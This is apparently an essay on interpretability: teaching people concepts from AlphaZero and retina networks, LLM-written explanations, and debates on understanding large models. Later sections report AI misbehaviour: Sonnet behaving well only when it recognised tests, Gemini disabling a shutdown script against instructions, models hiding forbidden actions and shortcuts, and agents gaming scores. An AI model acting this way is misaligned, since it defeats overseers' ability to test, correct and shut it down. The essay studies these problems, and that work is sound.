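A persuasive explanation can be false, like Haiku's account of carrying the one. One test of an explanation is whether people get better at the task when they are given it. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie used this idea to sort machine learning into three grades. Weak learning improves a system's performance. Strong learning also produces a statement of what the system has learned, such as a list of rules. In ultra-strong learning, that statement also makes people better at the task.

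Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, describe how researchers measure the third grade. Two similar groups study the same examples, but only one gets the machine's explanation. Both groups then work on new cases:

benefit = average score with the explanation − average score with examples alone

The second group is needed because people can learn a lot from examples without help. The instruction sheet for chick sexing, written by psychologists rather than a machine, would easily have passed this test. But an explanation that helps people may not be faithful to the system, since they might improve by using a cue that the system ignores.

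A few programs have reached the third grade. In earlier experiments, machine-learned rules helped people win a simple game and rediscover a method for sorting lists. Those programs output logical rules, and researchers wrote templates to turn the rules into words and pictures. A neural network usually outputs only moves or labels, so someone has to extract its knowledge before teaching it to people.

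### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search uses the network to explore possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

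They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find one, they took a position where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, and compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had rejected. They then looked for a list of numbers, v, that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

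Here z⁺ is the list of activations at one step of the chosen line, and z⁻ is the list at the same step of a rejected line. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, so the inequality requires the chosen line's score under v to be at least as high as the rejected line's at every step. For a concept that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. The method must also exclude a v made up entirely of zeros, which would satisfy every condition.

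Suppose that there are only two activations, and that the chosen line has to win by at least 1 at each step:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 1.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (1, 1.5) | (1, 0.5) |

The smallest solution is v = (1, 0), which uses the first activation and ignores the second. The real layer had 16,384 activations, and minimising the total pushes most of the numbers in v to zero. The problem is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and standard software can find it.

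This method produces many candidate concepts, some of which apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues first kept only the concepts they could teach to another network. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions showing that concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

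The researchers then checked for novelty, using the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from top-level human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activations on AlphaZero's games than from those on the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. A concept can pass the novelty filter even if some player has already thought of it, because the filter only compares how the network represents two samples of games.

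Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The counts below follow from the reported percentages:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
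| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. If the two sets were equally hard, and each puzzle were an independent test, a difference this large would arise by chance only a few times in 100. But the second set may have been easier, and without a control group we can't tell.

The players may also have become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves without learning the particular concepts. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, and the student network also improved somewhat on random positions after studying one concept. A second group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped distinguish these explanations. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the later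 puzzles and then chose another. In the journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) called the human study preliminary and a proof of concept, which seems right.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero puts a bishop where a pawn can attack it, then retreats. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to its final square. AlphaZero's detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the opponent's king, though it seems to waste a move. In one line of play, this lets AlphaZero give up its queen and still come out ahead. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the move "clever". This player solved none of the four puzzles for the concept at first, and two of four new ones later.

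Nobody gave the players a verbal rule for this concept. Schut and colleagues describe it as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, combined with exploiting tactical weaknesses. That description fits much good chess, so it probably wouldn't help a grandmaster find the bishop move. They also linked the concept to familiar ones such as controlling space, but a player couldn't tell from this when to make the detour. If the players did learn the concept, AlphaZero reached Michie's third grade without really reaching the second.

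### Learning to see sex in a retina

Researchers have had more success describing the retina's cues in words. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network to predict sex from photographs of healthy retinas. They then used software to alter photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

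Pictures like these are open to many interpretations, so the researchers used them only as a source of ideas. They wrote down 14 measurable differences that the pictures suggested and tested them on 100 photographs the network had never seen. The results supported nine of the differences. A second test of those nine on another 400 photographs, allowing for the number of tests, supported five.

The second test was important, because the first had greatly exaggerated the differences. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) give the sizes in an earlier version of the paper, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*. They use d, the gap between the male and female averages divided by the typical spread within each sex:

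| Difference in male eyes | d in the first 100 photographs | d in the next 400 | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel cover in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
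| Smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |

Some shrinkage is normal, because the differences that look largest in a small sample tend to be large partly by luck. Two of the confirmed differences only just passed the second test.

Delavari and colleagues argue in the earlier version that the network uses these differences, because the ideas for them came from the network. Their evidence shows that male and female eyes differ in these ways, but not that the network's answer depends on the differences. They could test this by, for example, lightening the ring around the disc in a photograph and checking whether the network's score changes.

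#### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues also tried to teach the cues to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Before the teaching, participants did 100 trials, each showing one male and one female retina, and tried to pick the male one. Ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, neither reliably better than guessing. Everyone then spent about 15 minutes on an illustrated presentation of the cues, then practised on 50 pairs with feedback. In the test afterwards, both groups were right about 66% of the time, according to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024).

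The ophthalmologists gained about 14 percentage points. The reported effect size, d = 2.63, compares that gain with the spread of participants' scores, so it isn't comparable with the values in the table.

Participants chose between a man's eye and a woman's, so their scores can be compared with a network's AUC, which measures how often it gets such pairs right. The network that had inspired the cues had an AUC of 0.66 on one collection and 0.73 on another, so the participants did about as well as it did on the first. Google's network, with an AUC of 0.97, would have done far better.

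No group practised without being told the cues, so the stated rules may not explain all of the participants' success. The effect sizes are another reason to doubt that they do. If the measurements follow bell curves, always picking the eye with more branching points would be right for about 58% of pairs. Someone who measured all five confirmed differences and combined them perfectly would be right for about 65%, even if the five were independent. The differences are almost certainly not independent, because a network of vessels with more branching points also tends to have more branches. Yet participants reached 66% by eye. They may have judged the vessels better than the software measured them, or they may have learned something from the practice pairs that nobody had told them.

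People can learn some visual skills from feedback alone. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* reports that people with no medical training could learn this way to recognise the overall look of an abnormal breast X-ray, although some participants never did. Even when every cue has a name, people may need practice to combine them. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* gives the example of faces, which people easily recognise as male or female by combining many cues that are each unreliable.

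#### How much the nameable cues explain

The statistical model that Yamashita and colleagues have developed since 2020 uses many more cues. It gives each eye a score, called the fundus sex index, from 0 (most male) to 1 (most female). The fundus is the back of the eye. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2024) lists the 42 measurements the model uses: four angles of major blood vessels, the position of the fovea relative to the optic disc, the shape of the disc, and four colour measurements at each of nine places.

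On average, women have more oval discs than men, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener area around the disc. The colour difference roughly agrees with the darker ring that Delavari and colleagues found in men, which makes both results more believable. Within each sex, the index's correlation with height is close to zero, so it isn't just an indirect measure of body size.

The index's AUC is about 0.80. Yamashita and colleagues describe it as 80.4% accurate for people over 40, but if the scores follow bell curves with the averages and spread they report, the accuracy is about 74%.

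We can now estimate how much of the network's skill the nameable cues account for, measured from the 0.5 that guessing gives:

(0.80 − 0.50) / (0.97 − 0.50) ≈ 64%

This leaves unexplained about a third of the advantage that Google's network has over guessing, or 30% if we use Korot and colleagues' AUC of 0.93 instead. The gap looks larger if we measure how far apart the male and female averages are. If the scores for each sex follow a bell curve, the AUC of 0.97 for Google's network means that the averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.2 for the index, so more than half of the separation is unexplained.

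These figures are rough because the index was tested on healthy eyes from one Japanese island, while the networks were tested on other populations. They may also favor the index. Its measurements came from clinical knowledge, so it could succeed partly through cues the networks don't use.

#### Looking for signs of disease

Sex is a convenient test case because the right answers are known, but a new sign of disease would be much more useful to doctors. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) uses a similar approach to look for differences in how diabetic eye disease appears in men and women. A network predicted patients' sex at least as well as earlier networks trained on small sets of photographs, which may mean that such differences exist.

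Other researchers use anomaly detection, in which a system learns what healthy eyes look like and flags anything unusual. In a 2026 review, *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues conclude that these systems can rediscover known signs of retinal disease without anyone labelling those signs. The systems work best on signs with strong contrast and clear edges, and often miss subtler ones. The researchers treat discovering new signs as something for the future.

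### Explanations that models liked and people did not learn from

Writing explanations by hand takes a lot of expert time, so Ai and colleagues tested whether language models could do it. They wanted to teach people how to choose the most informative test when looking for a single faulty part in an electrical circuit. The best strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to splitting the possible faults in half. If a fraction p of the possible faults is on the smaller side of the split, the expected information from the test, in bits, is

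−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit, while one that separates a single fault from the other seven gives 0.54 bits. The researchers scaled the scores so that the best available test always got 1.

A program first learned the strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models then turned the rules into plain English. Three models rated these explanations higher than the hand-written templates from earlier experiments, even though those templates had helped people learn. The researchers checked the best-rated explanations themselves and rejected some that did not account for how the circuit was connected.

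They then ran a trial with 144 people. Forty learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also got the language models' explanations, and 42 got short explanations written by experts. Everyone was tested on three tasks that all reward the same strategy: circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The type of explanation made no significant difference on any of the tasks (p = .32, .85 and .41).

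Ai and colleagues then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first test question. In this subgroup, people given the experts' explanations did much better on circuits than those given examples alone (d = 1.08) or the language models' explanations (d = 0.97). The language models' explanations again had no detectable benefit. But the 56 people were divided among three groups, the p-values were only just below .05, and the researchers tried several ways of dividing the participants. The result justifies another trial but is not yet good evidence that the experts' explanations work.

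There is stronger evidence that the models' ratings failed. The explanations the judges preferred were longer and more detailed than the experts', which went straight to the rule. A judge that doesn't have to learn the task may give a high rating to an explanation that is too much for a person to take in. The machine-written explanations came from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models might write better ones, but a high rating from another model wouldn't show that they were better.

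### Describing experts better than they describe themselves

Another study seems to point the other way. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations between maths tutors and children. Each conversation ended with a child's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's response and an expert's. They asked GPT-4o to extract the experts' thinking as a series of steps. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

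They then asked 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring to respond to new mistakes. Some had a guide, and everyone saw three example conversations with expert responses. GPT-4o graded each response from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring it was. The table shows how far the experts' average score was ahead of the novices':

| Guide for the novices | Experts' lead, in points |
|---|---|
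| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, based on the conversations but limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| The experts' own account | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, based on the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

Novices given the last guide scored about as well as the experts and 0.52 points better than novices given the experts' own account, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < .01).

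Most of this advantage was in caring, with a difference of 0.82 points. The difference in usefulness was small and could easily be due to chance. The successful guide has separate steps for acknowledging the child's effort and for ending with encouragement, whereas the experts' account includes encouragement only as one of ten options within a step. Most people already know that encouragement is kind, so the guide may have helped more by reminding novices to offer it than by revealing a hidden skill.

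However, the guide that GPT-4o wrote without the conversations also had steps about caring, and it worked no better than the experts' account. Reading the conversations therefore seems to have helped. The format also mattered, because GPT-4o lost its advantage when it had to fit what it had learned into three steps. The experts' account had three steps too, so its format, and not only a failure to explain what they knew, may have held it back. Novices also saw only one version of each guide, although GPT-4o wrote ten, and another might have done better or worse.

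Cho and colleagues report that their findings hold with other language models. But in Ai and colleagues' trial, three models' ratings did not predict what people learned. In Cho and colleagues' study, language models graded the novices' responses, and no children received them. The study shows that the guide changed how novices write, in ways that a model rates highly, but not whether children learn more from those responses.

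### Stating a rule and using it

A rule recovered from a machine can be hard to use, just as Ryle's stupid chess player could recite every maxim and still play badly. Nanda and colleagues wrote down the circular method for modular addition almost completely, but it is a poor way for a person to add two numbers, because working out the cosines takes much longer than doing the sum. Ai and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, explanations did harm when following them took more effort than solving the problem unaided.

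The most complete rule for the retina is the fundus sex index, but a doctor can't weigh its 42 measurements by eye. The five cues from Vancouver explain less of the networks' skill but are simple enough to teach in 15 minutes. People who learn them still get about a third of pairs wrong.

The grandmasters have the opposite problem. They may be able to use one of AlphaZero's ideas, but they can teach it only through more examples, and nobody can check it for exceptions as they could check a formula. A player who wants to win may not need that check, but a hospital that wants to know whether a network relies on features of the eye or of the camera needs a rule it can test, even if no doctor could apply it.

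## Can the rules of large models be understood at all?

Researchers have recovered one tiny network's rule for addition almost completely, but they understand only fragments of what large language models do. They disagree about how much further they can get. Some hope to understand whole models, while others want to understand only enough to fix particular problems. Sceptics doubt that a large model has any description short enough to help people. Another research programme looks for explanations that computers could use even if no person could read them.

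### Understanding the whole model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known optimistic case in April 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he bet that within 5 to 10 years researchers would have a reliable way, like an MRI scan for AI, to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He also set Anthropic the goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

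Amodei was confident mainly because of recent progress. Anthropic had learned to find millions of concepts in a model and to trace some of the steps between them, which nobody could do a year earlier. But it had found only about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. The 2027 goal also doesn't require full understanding, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing everything about the organ.

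Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, defends the more ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares studying a model from outside to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each run reveals a little, and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger shows the program's state directly, and programmers who start using one often find that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects a similar benefit when two explanations of a model's behaviour look the same from outside, such as when a model may be scheming. He also thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working on future models.

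As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's sparse models with a circuit that researchers found in 2022 for the simple task about Mary and John. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and didn't cover the model's neurons. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison favours the newer work, because his team trained new models to be readable while the 2022 researchers were explaining an existing one. He hopes the next step will be a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

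Gao allows that full understanding may be impossible. He also writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised for explanations. He takes this to mean that the field has clear ways to measure progress, but a sceptic could reasonably cite the same zero as evidence against him.

### Understanding enough to solve a problem

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once shared the aim of reverse-engineering networks completely, but in December 2025 Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had stopped pursuing it. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measures progress with "proxy tasks", tests that researchers can run today in place of the eventual goal. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others, who don't know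 what it is, try to find it.

The team was disappointed with the progress that it and others had made towards completely reverse-engineering models. Sparse autoencoders still had large errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers switched off one part of a model, other parts often compensated, which made the experiment hard to interpret. Models had also begun to work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, while most existing methods were designed for much simpler behaviour. The team thought human-level AI within two to five years was likely enough that it wanted results in that time.

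The researchers also regretted spending much of 2024 judging sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. They learned more from practical tests, such as detecting harmful requests, where simple probes did better than the autoencoders.

The DeepMind team's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. But Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction linked to being tested from Sonnet's activations while the model ran, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had found this direction by comparing just two prompts, and didn't need to know how Sonnet recognised a test.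 However, changing activations can have side effects, so it is hard to be sure how much of the rise came from removing Sonnet's awareness of the test.

Sometimes the team could explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and had been told that it would be shut down partway through. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked not to. The team read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

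*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. Lindsey's team had mainly aimed to break models down into understandable components and work out how those components interact. The team now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less useful guide, as with Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. People investigating these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking", and they may not be able to learn that from its output. Uninformative reasoning is also a problem for the simplest of DeepMind's methods, which worked in the Gemini investigation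 only because the model's reasoning was informative.

Some researchers think the pragmatic approach gives up too much. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if a method has to beat simpler alternatives on a benchmark, researchers will keep whatever scores well, whether or not it helps them understand anything. One commenter on the DeepMind post added that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The DeepMind team calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and does not want everyone to stop working on it.

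The two teams' decisions are good evidence that full understanding will take longer than many people had hoped, but weak evidence that it is impossible, because both teams also had limited time and urgent problems to work on.

### Too complicated for a short description

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has long thought mechanistic interpretability was a mistake. He and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. They say researchers shouldn't expect to explain a model neuron by neuron, just as meteorologists don't predict storms by following every molecule.

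Hendrycks and Hiscott's article also makes an argument from size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but people want an explanation they can hold in their heads, perhaps a kilobyte of text, which would mean compressing the model by a factor of about a billion. If this were possible, they argue, the model probably didn't need to be so big. A summary could cover the typical cases but would leave out the unusual ones, where a model is often most dangerous.

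They think the field's record supports them. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, does one task. The parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

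These cases show that many early explanations were too simple. The argument from size is weaker, because an explanation can be useful without fitting in one person's memory. No doctor knows all of medicine, but doctors can look up what they need for a particular patient. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend looking inside models for patterns of activity across many neurons and using those patterns to change behaviour, which is roughly what Lindsey's team did with Sonnet.

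*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) makes a more careful version of the argument. A player who follows three rules never loses at tic-tac-toe, even though there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows how many rules it would take to play Go that well. A player who learned any short list of rules for Go would probably still improve a lot by learning the rules left off it.

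A further problem is that networks that recognise objects or use language have to store many separate facts. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them. No one could work these facts out from a general principle, so a network that knows them has to store them.

Lillicrap and Kording therefore suggest that the best compact account of a network is how it was made: its architecture, its learning rule, what it was rewarded for and where its data came from. People can write this down in a few pages, apart from the data itself. Such an account can explain some behaviour. For example, once Google knew that a penalty had been applied to a model's reasoning, it could explain, without tracing any circuits, why the model had stopped mentioning its shortcuts.

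But a short description may not help explain a particular decision. AlphaZero learned without human games, so in principle one could reproduce its weights from the training program, the rules of chess and the random numbers used in training. A grandmaster who wanted to know why it moved a bishop would learn almost nothing from that description.

### Explanations for machines to use

The Alignment Research Center, which published the thought experiment about the diamond in the vault, wants to explain networks even if people cannot read the explanations. Its researchers hope a program could find an explanation while a model trains, then use it to estimate how the model will behave.

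Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu (2022) proposed heuristic arguments as a mathematical basis for this. Unlike a proof, which has to be certain, a heuristic argument gives a best estimate that may change when someone notices something new. It starts by assuming that things are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

Suppose a model does something dangerous only when two features, A and B, are both active, and each is active for 1 prompt in 10,000. If they are independent, the chance of danger is

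1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

A million random tests would have only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but a model that answered a billion prompts would do the dangerous thing about ten times. If someone notices that B is active in 1 of every 100 cases where A is, the estimate rises to 1 in a million. A proof that used only the two original frequencies could not rule out that A and B are always active together, so it could guarantee only that the model does the dangerous thing on at most 1 in 10,000 prompts.

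The same idea might help with the vault. A program could learn the usual explanation for why the camera shows a diamond, which is that the diamond is there. If a thief puts a picture in front of the camera, the video looks the same but the usual explanation no longer accounts for it. The program could then raise an alarm, even if nobody could read the explanation.

It is not yet clear how well this will work on real networks. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) tested ways of estimating the chance of very rare outputs from small language models. Methods that searched for prompts likely to cause the output did best. A method that modelled the network's internal activity did worse, but still beat random testing. This supports the programme only modestly, since the search methods didn't need an explanation of the network.

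### Do understandable parts add up?

Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable, people might not understand the whole model. For example, they might know all the rules of thumb a model uses for arithmetic without knowing which ones will determine its answer to an unusual sum.

Optimists reply that interpretability researchers have great advantages over scientists who study other complex systems. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that they can measure everything in a model and run as many experiments as their resources allow, while biologists have made great progress with imperfect measurements. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* adds that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

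This is a good reason to expect faster progress than in biology. But Lillicrap and Kording already assumed complete access to the network, and argued that people can see every weight and still not understand what it does. A model is also less like a closed system when its output is partly random and depends on the results of web searches.

Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each atom, and perhaps a similar description will work for networks. Lillicrap and Kording doubt it, at least for brains, because brain cells are not interchangeable like the atoms in a gas. The units of a trained network also differ from one another, so averaging over them could lose important information.

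A better reply is that a model's facts may be much harder to summarise than the way it uses them. To find the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Haiku first identifies the state as Texas. A researcher can understand that step without listing every city the model knows. This answers the argument about balloons quite well, but not the argument about Go. Go players don't need facts about the outside world, yet nobody has found a short set of rules for playing well.

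Lillicrap and Kording suggest a demanding test. A really useful description of how a network recognises images or plays Go would let people write an equally good program without training one. Researchers can do this for modular addition, and doing it for something like GPT-1 would greatly weaken the argument that networks are too complex to understand. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose about 20-fold as Google's Gemma 3 models became 100 times bigger. If explanations keep growing like this, and no higher-level description shortens them, the sceptics will look right in practice.

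### Can a computer find the circuits?

There is also a mathematical reason for doubt. Suppose someone wants the smallest set of neurons that gives the same answer as the full network on one input. They can easily check whether a proposed set gives that answer by switching off all the other neurons. But a network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible sets, which is about a billion for 30 neurons and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300.

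In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard, as are many similar problems. If a method could always find it in time that grew reasonably slowly with the size of the network, a large family of famous problems could be solved that efficiently too. Nobody has found such a method for any of them, and most computer scientists think none exists. The problem is still hard for networks with few layers, and when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. The proofs are about simple layered networks, but transformers contain networks of this kind.

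The problem is even harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Then even checking a proposed circuit may require a long search for an input on which its output differs from the network's. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits often look right on the data researchers used to find them but fail on other data.

However, there are easier versions of the problem. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate four standards for a small circuit with a toy network. It has two inputs, x and y, and six parts. Its output is 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1:

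- Part 1 copies y.
- Parts 2 and 3 both copy x.
- Parts 4 and 5 are both 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1.
- Part 6 is always 0.

Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the output always equals y.

| Standard | What it requires | A circuit that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks the circuit | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
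| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | Part 1 |

The circuit in the second row could be smaller, because part 1 still gives the right answer when parts 2 and 3 are removed together. Removing one part at a time doesn't reveal this. The circuit in the third row has no unnecessary parts, but it suggests a more complicated rule than the one in the last row. This is another way that more than one explanation can fit the same network.

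The weaker standards take much less computation to meet. For a network with a million parts, a computer can find a quasi-minimal circuit in about 20 checks, while the method that guarantees a locally minimal one could need up to about a trillion. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular method, which removes parts one by one, gives useful results because it is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits. These circuits may contain many unimportant parts.

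The hardness results need not stop researchers in practice, because they describe the worst case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved decades ago that training even a three-neuron network is NP-hard in general, yet companies successfully train networks with millions of neurons. The networks that engineers train may likewise be easier to analyse than the worst case. Researchers can also translate the search for a circuit on one input into a well-studied logic problem that existing software often handles well. They also don't always need the smallest circuit. The bracket-counting circuit predicted the model's mistakes even though nobody proved it was the smallest possible.

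Adolfi and colleagues agree that their results "should not paralyze" efforts to interpret networks. But they think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks don't have a structure that makes ideal circuits easy to find.

Hadad and colleagues connect a standard image-recognition network and a proposed circuit to the same input, then use software to prove that their outputs stay close for every input within a small range, not just for tested inputs. Circuits found by the usual testing could fail after tiny changes to the input. These networks are far smaller than leading language models, and the guarantees cover only the chosen ranges. The worst-case results would matter much less if the difficulty of proving such guarantees turned out to grow slowly with network size. If researchers had to keep weakening the guarantees to get any answer at all, the worst-case results would probably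 be part of the reason.

### Ruling out a dangerous behaviour

Finding a problem takes much less understanding than showing that there is none. Lindsey's team needed only one direction in Sonnet's activations to reveal misbehaviour that the tests had missed. To show that Sonnet would never misbehave, the team would have had to consider every other part of the model and every situation it might be in.

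A commenter on Gao's post thinks full understanding of a model is unattainable, because models contain too much detail for a person to take in. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that nothing else in the model could change the answer. Gao could reply that an explanation can be far more reliable than a simple behavioural test without being certain. The commenter used to be more optimistic about such explanations, but now thinks they are hard to achieve in practice too, partly because one part of a model can compensate for another. Settling for less than certainty would also bring the ambitious programme closer to the pragmatic one.

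Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël objects that nobody has properly specified how this would work. One difficulty is that a model needs a concept of deception to understand a detective novel, so finding a feature for deception doesn't show that the model deceives people. Harmless features could also combine into a harmful plan.

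Neel Nanda suggested a less demanding goal in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, if people combine it with other safety methods. The chance of noticing a given concept on one occasion would be 81% (0.9 × 0.9). If a dangerous plan used that concept many times, the chance of noticing it at least once would rise towards 90% but never above it, because one concept in ten would always go undetected.

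Monitoring several concepts helps more. If a plan needed three concepts, and the method had an independent 10% chance of missing each one, it would miss all three in only 1 in 1,000 cases. But the misses may not be independent. A method that misses one concept because it is unusual, or because training has taught the model to hide it, may miss related concepts for the same reason. Monitoring more concepts doesn't help if the method misses them all together, just as having more people label the same photograph doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

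Partial understanding therefore already helps people find problems, and using several methods together could make a dangerous model much harder to miss. But partial understanding can't yet support a claim that a model is safe in situations very different from its tests.

Tests with planted behaviour could change people's minds about how much of a model we need to understand. If investigators could reliably find hidden goals in models trained to conceal them, with few false alarms, full understanding would be less necessary. Gao's case for it would be stronger if a model passed such an investigation and later did something dangerous through a mechanism that nobody had looked for.

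### Who understands an explanation that a machine holds?

AI agents already do some of this work. In the Goodfire study of Qwen, they ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and DeepMind's team lists automated investigations among the field's successes. Future agents might produce an account of a whole model that is much too long for anyone to read. Lillicrap and Kording suggested in 2019 that superhuman systems might understand networks that people never could.

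Whether this would help people depends partly on whether they could check it. A program can check all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, so people can know that the theorem is true without reading them. Similarly, an agent could supply a very long proof that a network's accuracy is above 95%, and people could rely on the result if they understood the claim and trusted the checker. A hospital might be satisfied with that, but a doctor who wanted to learn about the retina would not.

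Most explanations of language models don't come with proofs. If people accept an agent's account of another model without checking it, they have to trust the agent, and they may be no better able to judge the agent than the model it is explaining. The agent could make things up, as activation oracles can, or look for ways to score well without solving the problem, as the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong research did.

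People could still test such an account without reading all of it. They could choose situations the agent had never seen, ask it to predict what the model would do and which part would be responsible, and then switch that part off to check. They could also ask about one decision at a time, which might need only a short answer. People already depend on science they haven't checked themselves, but somebody has usually understood each piece of it. An explanation that a machine produced and holds might include pieces that no person has ever understood.

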